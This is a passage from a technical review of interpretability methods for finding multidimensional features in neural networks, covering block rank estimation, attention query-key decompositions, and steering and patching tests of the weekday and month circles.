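The measures also describe blocks, which may not match features. Three separate one-dimensional features of equal strength in one block can give a stable rank of 3. A six-dimensional feature split between two blocks can look like two three-dimensional ones. The DINOv3 result also does not apply to every model. In MolmoAct2, the mean stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks was about 5.3.

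### Pruning generous blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi remove unneeded dimensions during training. For each group, they multiply the decoder by the encoder to get the matrix that turns an activation into the group's contribution. They then penalize this matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The penalty shrinks all the singular values and pushes weak ones towards zero, so it acts on dimensions much as the usual sparsity penalty acts on atoms.

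They tested it on artificial activations, each combining 8 of 128 features that had between one and eight dimensions. The autoencoder had 128 groups of ten directions and kept eight groups active, matching the true numbers of features and active features. They measured a group's rank by counting the singular values needed to reach 90 per cent of the sum of their squares.

Without the penalty, groups for one-dimensional features had an average rank of 7.1, and groups for eight-dimensional features had 8.1. The penalty lowered these averages to 4.2 and 7.9, while the variance explained fell only from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent. The estimate for one-dimensional features was therefore closer to the correct value, but still about four times too high.

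A stronger penalty might prune more, but it could also remove real dimensions of rare features. Suppose that a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and has variance v in one dimension when it is present. If its group reproduces that dimension at a scale s between 0 and 1, the average error plus the penalty is

pv(1 − s)² + λs,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best scale is s = 1 − λ/(2pv), or zero if this is negative. With v = 1 and λ = 0.02, the group keeps the dimension at 90 per cent of its size if the feature appears in one input in ten. If the feature appears in one input in a hundred, the best scale is zero and the dimension disappears, even though it is just as strong whenever the feature is present. Many features in language are rare, so a single penalty could underestimate their rank while leaving too many dimensions in common ones.

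### The experiment with mixed block sizes

The most direct solution is to provide blocks of different sizes and let training match them to the features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this in August 2026 on artificial data with 64 straight-line features and 64 curved ones. They used 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional blocks and 90 three-dimensional blocks. There were therefore two one-dimensional blocks for every straight-line feature and two larger blocks for every curved one, a better match than anyone could choose for a real network.

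They tried four rules for selecting the active blocks, and all four failed.

The first rule kept the blocks with the largest norms, as in an ordinary block-sparse featurizer. Three-dimensional blocks tend to have larger norms because their norms include contributions from more directions, so the rule selected them too often. Most of the straight features ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and recovery of the curved features fell sharply.

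The second rule divided each norm by √b, where b is the number of dimensions, to correct for this advantage. The featurizer then favoured one-dimensional blocks too much. This can happen, for example, when a feature's points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The correct three-dimensional block always has a norm of 1, which the rule reduces to 0.58. A one-dimensional block along one axis of the sphere keeps its full norm, which exceeds 0.58 for 42 per cent of the points, so it would rank above the correct block for those points.

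The third rule, based on description length, subtracted λb from each norm, with an adjustable λ. This penalty has some theoretical support, because in the probabilistic model of Fel and colleagues, the penalty for activating a block also increases roughly in proportion to its dimension. But the rule failed in a similar way to the second.

Jerpelea and Ananthram suspected that keeping a fixed number of blocks was incompatible with their loss terms. In their fourth attempt, they replaced this rule with JumpReLU, which keeps whatever exceeds a threshold, and added a penalty on the number of active blocks. This did not work either.

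The problem with mixed sizes seems to be training rather than how well they describe the data. The researchers found that a featurizer with mixed blocks would reach a lower loss than one with equal blocks if it assigned features to blocks optimally, but training did not find this assignment. In their explanation, each feature becomes attached to a block during the first passes through the data. Moving it to a block of a better size would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it, and gradient descent does not follow such a path. They suggest that something like Tournament Top-K, their rule for making overlapping blocks compete, may be necessary, but they did not develop it for mixed sizes.

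They describe these failures without giving recovery scores, so it is unclear how far each rule fell short. The experiment also covers only one kind of featurizer on artificial data. Even so, the result is discouraging, because real activations would add uncertainty about the number of features and their sizes.

### How the rules compare

Each way of setting the rank relies on a different assumption:

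| Rule | How it sets the rank | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral threshold | Keep the strongest dimensions up to a fixed share of the total | The feature is already isolated, and whatever falls below the threshold is noise |
| Merging | Join small subspaces that share enough information | Parts of one feature depend on each other more than on other features |
| Pruning | Start with generous blocks and penalise extra dimensions | Each block starts with one whole feature, and its weak dimensions are unnecessary |
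| Mixed sizes | Offer blocks of several fixed sizes | The range of sizes is roughly right, and training can match features to blocks |
| Description length | Choose the block size that needs the fewest bits | One size is suitable for the whole dictionary |

A spectral threshold is the simplest of these rules, and it works well when matched pairs of examples have isolated the feature, as in contrastive covariance, which uses a 99 per cent threshold. When applied to unprocessed activations, it counts everything that varies. Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 dimensions to capture 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 activations for prompts about time, and 33 for prompts about geography. The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of threshold when a feature's variance declines gradually. Under the same assumptions as before, the curve block would have seven dimensions at a 90 per cent threshold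 and at least ten at 99 per cent.

Merging doesn't rely on weak dimensions being noise, since even a weak dimension can depend strongly on the rest of its feature. However, it cannot produce a subspace smaller than the ones it starts with, such as Huang and Hahn's 32-dimensional blocks in GPT-2. It could also join two distinct features that often occur together.

Merging and pruning avoid the problem that made mixed sizes fail, because a subspace can grow or shrink without its feature having to move to another subspace. Pruning is also easier to combine with overlapping blocks, which makes it the most practical of these options for features in superposition. But its only direct test on features of known dimension gave a poor estimate for one-dimensional features.

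Newer work has not settled on an adaptive method. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, from November 2026, still gives every group the same number of directions. It starts each guided group from the strongest directions in image patches that show one kind of object. The strengths of those directions could be used to choose a different number for each kind of object, but this would again require a threshold, as well as labels for the objects.

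## Can attention scores be decomposed without naming the features first?

Methods that use partitions, blocks or regions decompose one activation at a time, but an attention score depends on two tokens. Contrastive covariance handles both tokens together, but researchers must first choose a feature and supply matched and mismatched pairs for it. Several newer methods split attention scores without such pairs. Nearly all of them build the score from pairs of single directions, and no published test shows any of them recovering query-key features of different ranks.

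### Pairs of subspaces

Leaving out the division by the square root of the head's dimension, the score between token t and token s is

xₜᵀ Ω xₛ, with Ω = W_QᵀW_K,

where xₜ and xₛ are the activations, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that turn activations into queries and keys. With activations of 4,096 numbers and a head of 128 dimensions, Ω has about 16.8 million entries but a rank of at most 128. Decomposing the scores into features means writing Ω as a sum:

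Ω = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Feature g has two matrices with r_g columns each, U_g for queries and V_g for keys. It adds (U_gᵀxₜ) · (V_gᵀxₛ) to the score. For example, suppose a head links a weekday to earlier mentions of the same day. If θ and φ are the two days' angles on the weekday circle, the feature adds

cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ),

which is largest when the days are the same. A single direction on each side would give only one of the two products, so this match has rank two.

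The query and the key need not represent the same property. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that match a first name in the query with a title, such as "Aunt", in the key.

There are infinitely many ways to write Ω as such a sum. Every method therefore adds a requirement, such as perpendicular directions or few active terms, and the features it finds depend partly on that requirement.

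### The coordinate problem

A simpler plan would be to collect a head's queries and keys and run an existing activation method on each collection. The trouble is that only the dot products between queries and keys matter to the head. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace every query q by Mᵀq and every key k by M⁻¹k. The new score is

(Mᵀq)ᵀ(M⁻¹k) = qᵀMM⁻¹k = qᵀk,

the same as before. One can build M into the weights, so two models with different queries and keys can compute exactly the same function.

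In two dimensions, let each query (q₁, q₂) become (q₁ + 2q₂, q₂) and each key (k₁, k₂) become (k₁, k₂ − 2k₁). Suppose that before this change, contrastive covariance gave ΔC = diag(1, 0.2) for some feature.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of any query and key | qᵀk | qᵀk |
| Angle between the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | 26.6° |
| Distance between queries that differ by (0, 1) | 1 | 2.24 |
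| Distance between queries that differ by (2, −1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Singular values of ΔC | 1 and 0.2 | 1.89 and 0.11 |
| Largest singular value's share of the squared Frobenius norm | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Rank by the 99 per cent rule | 2 | 1 |

The exact rank of ΔC is 2 in both cases. Its diagonal entries also add up to 1.2 in both, because their sum is the average difference in score between matched and mismatched keys. But former near neighbours are now far apart, and the estimated rank has changed, although the head behaves exactly as before.

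Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in general, if a change of weights alters a quantity but preserves the model's function, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the function. Angles and distances among queries alone, or among keys alone, can change in this way.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, partly constrains the coordinates during training by favouring versions in which the query and key weights are about equally large. Still, a head never compares one query with another, so the distance between two queries has no direct role in what it computes.

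Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which limits this freedom. It divides a head's dimensions into planes and rotates queries and keys in each plane by an angle that depends on the token's position. To preserve the scores at every offset between tokens, M must commute with these rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one change of scale per plane. For a head with 128 dimensions, M then has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Angles within a plane become meaningful, but the relative sizes of the planes are still arbitrary, so Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about distances.

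Activation methods are therefore risky here. Neighbor distance minimization compares distances, block-sparse featurizers rank blocks by their norms, and sparse autoencoders minimize squared error, so each could return different features for two heads that behave identically.

One way to avoid the problem is to work with Ω, which M doesn't change. Raza, Bilal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Attend at the Right Resolution* to make attention more efficient. They use the singular value decomposition Ω = UΣVᵀ to define standard coordinates, Σ^½Uᵀxₜ for queries and Σ^½Vᵀxₛ for keys. The dot products of the query and key coordinates are the original scores.

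We can also call two queries close if they give similar scores to typical keys. The squared distance between q and q′ is then (q − q′)ᵀC(q − q′), where C is the covariance matrix of the keys, and M cancels out. Neighbor distance minimization could use either kind of distance, though a distance that doesn't depend on M won't necessarily separate the features.

### Singular vectors of a head's weights

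The singular value decomposition also gives the simplest unsupervised split of a head:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. Each term is a candidate feature of rank one, with direction u for queries and v for keys. Finding these candidates requires no data or training. Several groups had noticed that the candidates often resemble interpretable features, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated why in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

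One experiment added an attention head to the kind of small network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The network had to store and recover 20 features using ten dimensions, and the head had to attend to a token when one particular feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, with singular vectors along those two features. The two features had also become orthogonal to all the others. In a network with 100 features and 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

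Franco and colleagues proved that, for a single pair with directions a and b, the singular vectors are proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹a and (YYᵀ)⁻¹b,

where the columns of X and Y are the directions of all features that occur in queries and keys. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these vectors point exactly along a and b. Otherwise they tilt away from directions that many other features share. The tilt can be modest. When the researchers made the spread almost as uneven as their highest estimate for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

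Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features lie along singular vectors, then a few terms should account for the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) introduced this idea. The newer study subtracts the average score of the other tokens before counting terms, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

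The researchers tested heads in Pythia-160M that help complete sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the store. These heads typically needed only one to four terms, and the number fell during training. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few terms, so the heads' low rank can't explain the result.

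The largest contributions often came from terms with the smallest singular values, so setting a rank threshold on the weights could discard the terms that determine where the head attends. A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to an input of fixed length along a direction, but the actual contribution also depends on how far the activations extend in that direction.

A more basic weakness is that the decomposition doesn't show which singular vectors belong to the same multidimensional feature, although Franco and colleagues allow for features that span several. The weekday match consists of two equally strong terms, so the decomposition determines only their plane, and the singular vectors can be any two perpendicular axes in it. If an unrelated feature has the same strength, the singular vectors can mix it with the weekdays. In the experiment with 20 pairs, the researchers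 set target strengths that fell steadily from 26 to 7, which avoided such ties.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes an automated search for the meaning of the top three singular vectors in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. The search found that a single head can have several interpretations, but labelling the vectors separately afterwards can't establish whether two of them form one feature.

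### Position and content in images

In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) divide each image patch's activation into the average over all images and positions, the difference between that average and the average at the patch's position, and the remainder, which they call content. They then project these parts onto each head's singular vectors to see whether a term matches content with content, position with position, or one with the other.

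The researchers applied the method to 5,000 images in DINOv2 and in a vision transformer trained with labels. As a check, they trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its content part, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Terms involving content accounted for most of the interaction in both models, and most single terms specialised in one kind of information. DINOv2 linked content with position more than the other model did and spread its interactions over more terms.

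This split needs no labels because the position of every patch is known, but the researchers still had to choose position as a factor. All other properties remain together in the content part. Doshi and colleagues describe the terms as independent channels because a query along one term's u gets no score from a key along another term's v. That independence is a property of the weights, and activations along two channels can still depend on each other. For example, the two terms of the weekday match are independent in this sense, but both represent the same property of a token.

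### Sums over pairs of atoms

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to split the score. Suppose an autoencoder writes the query token's activation as Σ aᵢdᵢ and the key token's as Σ bⱼdⱼ, where the d's are atoms and the a's and b's are their strengths. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ Ω dⱼ) + terms for bias and reconstruction error.

With 64 active atoms on each token, the double sum has 4,096 terms. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the descriptions of the atoms in the largest terms.

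In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to repeat the name of an aunt, Sally. The important heads matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed these features from the key for "Sally", but only where the heads compute their scores. The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

The method also revealed unexpected mechanisms. When the model answered whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended when the color matched the fruit and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

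The sum over pairs is exact only if it includes the error terms, which sometimes hid the source of a feature. The sum also covers only one token's score at a time, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues could calculate the scores of competing tokens but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

### How atoms scatter a match

Pairs of atoms are a poor unit for multidimensional features. Suppose that an autoencoder has one atom for each weekday, and a head matches weekdays by their position on the circle. The seven atoms form 49 pairs, with these values of dᵢᵀΩdⱼ:

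| Days apart on the circle | Number of pairs | Contribution per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.623 |
| 2 | 14 | −0.223 |
| 3 | 14 | −0.901 |

None of the contributions is zero. In a text that mentions Tuesday twice, the list for those two tokens would include a Tuesday–Tuesday term, and a text that mentions Friday twice would produce a Friday–Friday term. A reader could easily mistake these for separate features, although the head uses a single rank-two match for both. If several atoms were active for each day, even one match would spread over many terms. The 77 month atoms that Dalili and Mahdavi selected in Mistral 7B would form 5,929 pairs.

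Arranging the 49 contributions in a seven-by-seven matrix reveals the structure, because the matrix has only two non-zero singular values, both 3.5. But someone must first pick out the seven atoms, and doing this without labels is the same regrouping problem as before, now on the query and key sides at once.

A rank of two alone also wouldn't prove that the match is a single feature. In another of Kamath and colleagues' prompts, the model has to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a name from earlier in the text. One interaction matched "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and another matched features for the names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. Pairs that mixed the two interactions contributed little, so the researchers concluded that the matrix of contributions has rank at least two. This rank comes from two different reasons for attending to "Sue", whereas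 the rank of two for weekdays comes from two coordinates of one reason.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated every pair's contribution from the weights, without running the models on any text. They studied three models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 families. For each atom, they applied softmax to its scores with all other atoms, as if the atoms were tokens competing for attention. They called an atom a query specialist if ten targets received more than 95 per cent of this simulated attention.

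Removing a query specialist changed the real attention from its token far more than removing a comparable atom did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. The weights therefore identify atoms that affect attention. But a count of ten targets doesn't distinguish ten unrelated properties from ten pieces of one manifold.

### Learning which pairs matter

Most pairs of atoms have little effect on attention. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, trained a model to find the pairs with a larger effect. They learned one dictionary for queries and another for keys, with 2,400 atoms each, in three layers of GPT-2 Small. They aimed to reproduce the attention weights rather than the queries and keys. Much of the variation in scores is in tokens that get almost no weight after softmax, so reproducing it would waste capacity.

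The researchers encountered the coordinate problem in this work. Many different queries and keys produce the same attention, so the dictionaries could have learned arbitrarily rotated versions of the original queries and keys. The researchers added two losses to keep the learned versions close to the originals, but later thought that better training might make these losses unnecessary.

The two dictionaries and the layer's 12 heads gave about 69 million combinations of query direction, key direction and head. Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask to keep only the combinations that helped to reproduce the attention patterns. It kept between 25,000 and 51,000, less than 0.1 per cent, and the reproduced patterns were still highly accurate. The researchers could interpret most of the directions they sampled at random, but many others remained obscure.

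The mask penalises each pair separately, so it can damage a multidimensional match. In the weekday example, it might drop the 14 weak pairs for days two apart. The remaining matrix would have rank seven instead of two, and the circle would look like a set of unrelated links.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to summarise interactions between features as rules. Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but other features were hard to describe concisely. A match spread over dozens of feature pairs would be hard to state briefly in such rules, even if a short formula described the whole subspace.

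### Splitting the weights by their effects

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weight matrices themselves. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which can outnumber the matrix's dimensions to allow for superposition. They train the decomposition so that each input needs only a few pieces and the others can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the output. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the removals that change the output most.

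This criterion largely avoids the coordinate problem because it depends on the model's output, not on distances between queries. It also allows a single piece of the attention matrices to span several heads, as pieces typically did in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A singular value decomposition of each head would break up a mechanism that spans several heads.

Attention scores come from interactions between a query piece and a key piece. One pair detected "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The same query piece also interacted with a second key piece, and this pair had mostly the same role as the first.

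Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components, which could in principle have any rank. They rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces without it. But an interpretable piece can be part of a larger feature, as an atom for Tuesday is part of the weekday circle.

### Features of different ranks

Lee and colleagues expected varying ranks to be an obstacle, and as of December 2026, no published method appears to have overcome it. Methods based on singular vectors, pairs of atoms or masks all use rank-one units. Clustering the pieces of weight matrices comes closest, but no one has tested whether the clusters recover query-key features of known rank.

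Raza and colleagues choose a different rank for each head, using the entropy of its singular values and a limit on the approximation error. But this is the rank of the whole head. A head of rank six could contain six one-dimensional features, three two-dimensional features or a single six-dimensional feature.

The most practical next step may be to merge rank-one terms whose activities share information across many tokens, on both the query side and the key side, much as Huang and Hahn merge subspaces of activations. Stretching or rotating the contents of either subspace can change a distance but not the mutual information, so the coordinate problem affects mutual information less. As with activations, this method could also merge distinct matches that often occur together, such as those for "Mary" and for the names of aunts.

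The artificial heads that Lee and colleagues trained contain features of known rank, but the coordinates within each feature are independent. A method that correctly split these features into one-dimensional ones would therefore appear to fail if tested on them. Circles or spheres would be better test cases.

### Components with the same visible behavior

The other obstacle Lee and colleagues foresaw is that several components may have the same observable effect. In their box experiment, for example, order and object identity both lead to the same box in an ordinary prompt. The two interactions that favour "Sue" pose the same problem, as do the two overlapping interactions with the linking verb.

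If two components would each raise the same token's attention score by the same amount, the head's output is the same whichever one is responsible, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases from that head's output alone.

Components that direct attention to the same target can differ in when they do so. Wynroe and Sharkey found two query directions that both direct attention to names. One was active on prepositions and conjunctions, and the other on titles that usually come before a name. Heads also responded to the two directions with different strengths.

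Telling apart components that contribute under similar conditions requires inputs on which they disagree. Someone who already suspects that the components track order and identity can write a prompt in which the two favour different boxes. Without a hypothesis, one could search ordinary text for pairs of tokens where one component adds a lot to the score and the other adds little or lowers it. People would still have to interpret the results, but they wouldn't have to guess the features beforehand. Such pairs may be rare, so the search could require a lot of text.

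We can also distinguish components by where their input comes from. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, Franco and Crovella use singular vectors to trace the signals that earlier heads send to later ones. If two components get their input from different heads, changing one of those heads should affect one component more than the other.

Removing components one at a time is less reliable, because others may compensate. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect later heads normally take over when earlier ones stop attending.

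Two components may also agree on every input that the model ever encounters. Their combined contribution is UVᵀ, where U and V contain the columns of both. For any invertible matrix A of the right size,

UVᵀ = (UA)(VA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ,

so one can mix the columns and divide them into two different components without changing a single score. In that case, the scores determine only the combined subspaces, and any division between the two components is a matter of convention.

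## How can one tell whether a discovered subspace is a feature the model uses?

A subspace can summarise a network's activations well even if the network does not use it. Researchers make four different claims about the subspaces they find, and can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace compresses the data | It describes new activations accurately and briefly | Whether its contents have a meaning or an effect |
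| A person can interpret it | A description predicts which new inputs activate it, and where in it they lie | Whether the network uses it |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | Changing only its contents changes the output as predicted, and similar changes elsewhere do not | Which positions in it matter, and how later layers use them |
| Its whole geometry carries meaning | Natural inputs occupy the intermediate positions, and moving through them changes behaviour to match | Whether the same is true of other concepts |

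These claims are partly independent. For instance, in Huang and Hahn's tests on GPT-2, one of the most influential subspaces resembled a subspace that nobody could interpret. The weekday circle fits seven days into about two dimensions in an order anyone can recognise, so it easily meets the standards for compression and interpretation, and the debate is about the other two claims.

### Changing the day in a prompt

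To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts correctly and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about chance, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

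The researchers intervened at the token for the starting day. They took the top five principal components of the activations there and fitted a linear map from them to the ideal weekday circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of "Monday" could influence the answer.

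In early layers, replacing the part of the activation in the two-dimensional plane changed the model's answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. Two dimensions are therefore enough for later layers to identify the day named in the prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. Because the researchers also averaged out the rest of the activation, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on the plane alone.

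They also tried points at other angles and distances from the centre. In Mistral, the predicted day depended on the angle. This result fits both a continuous ring and a circle cut into seven sectors, because the researchers recorded only the model's top answer.

The researchers used labelled days to find the plane in these experiments. When they instead used the plane they had found by clustering autoencoder atoms, the intervention worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits (scores before softmax), compared with 2.58 for the supervised plane. At layer 6, the clustered plane produced a lead of 2.32 logits, while the supervised plane from layer 8 had no effect. The researchers still needed labels to place the days within the clustered plane, but not to find the plane itself.

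### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, examined the positions between the days. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations and another through the seven average output distributions.

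They steered the model from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. On the ideal circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, far from every day. Steering along the curve moved probability through the intervening days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. For days of the week, the outputs' total deviation from the natural output curve was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

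They then chose a smooth path through the natural output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42.

This is good evidence that steering works better when it follows the arrangement of the days, but weaker evidence that the points between the days mean anything, because those points come from interpolation. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the days in advance, and they note that the outputs in their tasks were the concepts themselves. At layer 28 of 32, an activation between Tuesday and Wednesday may just split the probability between those two answers.

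### Seven spokes instead of a ring

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested directly whether the ring is continuous. They fitted the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, but used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the day token's activation at layer 2 and read the result at the final full stop, in layer 28 of Llama and Mistral and layer 42 of GPT-2 XL. Day names have only 2.1 per cent of the next-token probability at that full stop, compared with 73.9 per cent in the arithmetic prompts, so the task doesn't force the model to choose among seven answers.

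When the researchers moved an activation around Llama's ring at constant speed, the output changed in seven steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The steps also appeared when they repeated the early steering on arithmetic prompts. The smoothness that Wurgaft and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on steering close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

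The researchers also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the late activation. In all three models, sensitivity to changes along the ring was lowest at the seven days. In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes. The table shows sensitivity between the days divided by sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
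|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong along the ring in two models and weak in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues interpret the seven minima as seven states because earlier research found that networks often respond less to small changes around naturally occurring activations. They concede that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural activation.

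The steps could also simply come from the seven day names in the model's vocabulary, whose probabilities rise and fall as the activation passes each day. The researchers removed the 14 weekday tokens from Llama's output, each name with and without a leading space. The overall change in the output became much smaller but still had seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. Each day's name peaked mainly near its own day, while the tokens that most clearly peaked at all seven days were unrelated to weekdays. These tokens' output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than random tokens' were. The day names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

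### What could lie between two days?

The most natural candidate is the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. On a continuous ring, each day would span about 51 degrees, so times near midnight should lie about 26 degrees from noon. The largest shift they measured was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Clock time varied mostly along a direction at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

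Steering gave the same result. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the "late minus early" direction, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect on the hour.

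Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, not along the arc towards the other day, and their average radius fell by 21 to 27 per cent. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart; the two groups of activations for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. This is a weakness because neighbouring days are the best test of a continuous ring. The point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday's position, so it would be a poor way to represent uncertainty between those two days.

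Finally, the researchers looked for anything that fills the arcs, using nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day. The arcs did not look empty at first, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. The researchers then replaced the last word of each held-out excerpt with each of the seven days and found that the preceding text shifted all seven activations together. After they subtracted each excerpt's average of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven clusters with nothing systematically filling the arcs. The arcs are therefore empty only relative to each excerpt's average.

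These results are evidence against a continuous ring, and they weaken the already doubtful case that the weekdays form an irreducible feature. The evidence for a shared subspace still holds, because the seven days lie in calendar order in a few dimensions and changing their positions changes the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays. A concept with only seven values is especially likely to have discrete states, and they have not tested a continuous concept such as color.

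### Circles that nobody needs for arithmetic

A circle can also arise for reasons unrelated to calendar calculations. Karkada and colleagues' proof is about word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Because the normalised frequency for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair puts the months on a circle, and weaker pairs add ripples.

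The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that named two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A word-embedding model has no later layers that could use the circle for arithmetic. A language model may therefore have such a circle simply because of the statistics of its training text.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but adds in another way. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, instead of moving half a turn around the circle.

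The model does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but the circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from questions about months into addition prompts produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60 per cent of cases. The subspace also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March.

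The model does use circles for this sum, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 lies four-tenths of the way round. The researchers could also steer answers about days, months and hours using directions fitted to ordinary addition, though they had to enlarge the features tenfold. Removing just 28 neurons at layer 18 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

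This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues. Later layers can get the starting day from the circle at its token, while other subspaces at the last token do the addition. Changing the circle would then change the answer even though the model never rotates it. Successful interventions on a subspace therefore don't show that the model computes with its shape. However, the two teams studied different models, and Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards.

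### How patching can mislead

An intervention can make it seem that a model uses a subspace that it normally does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

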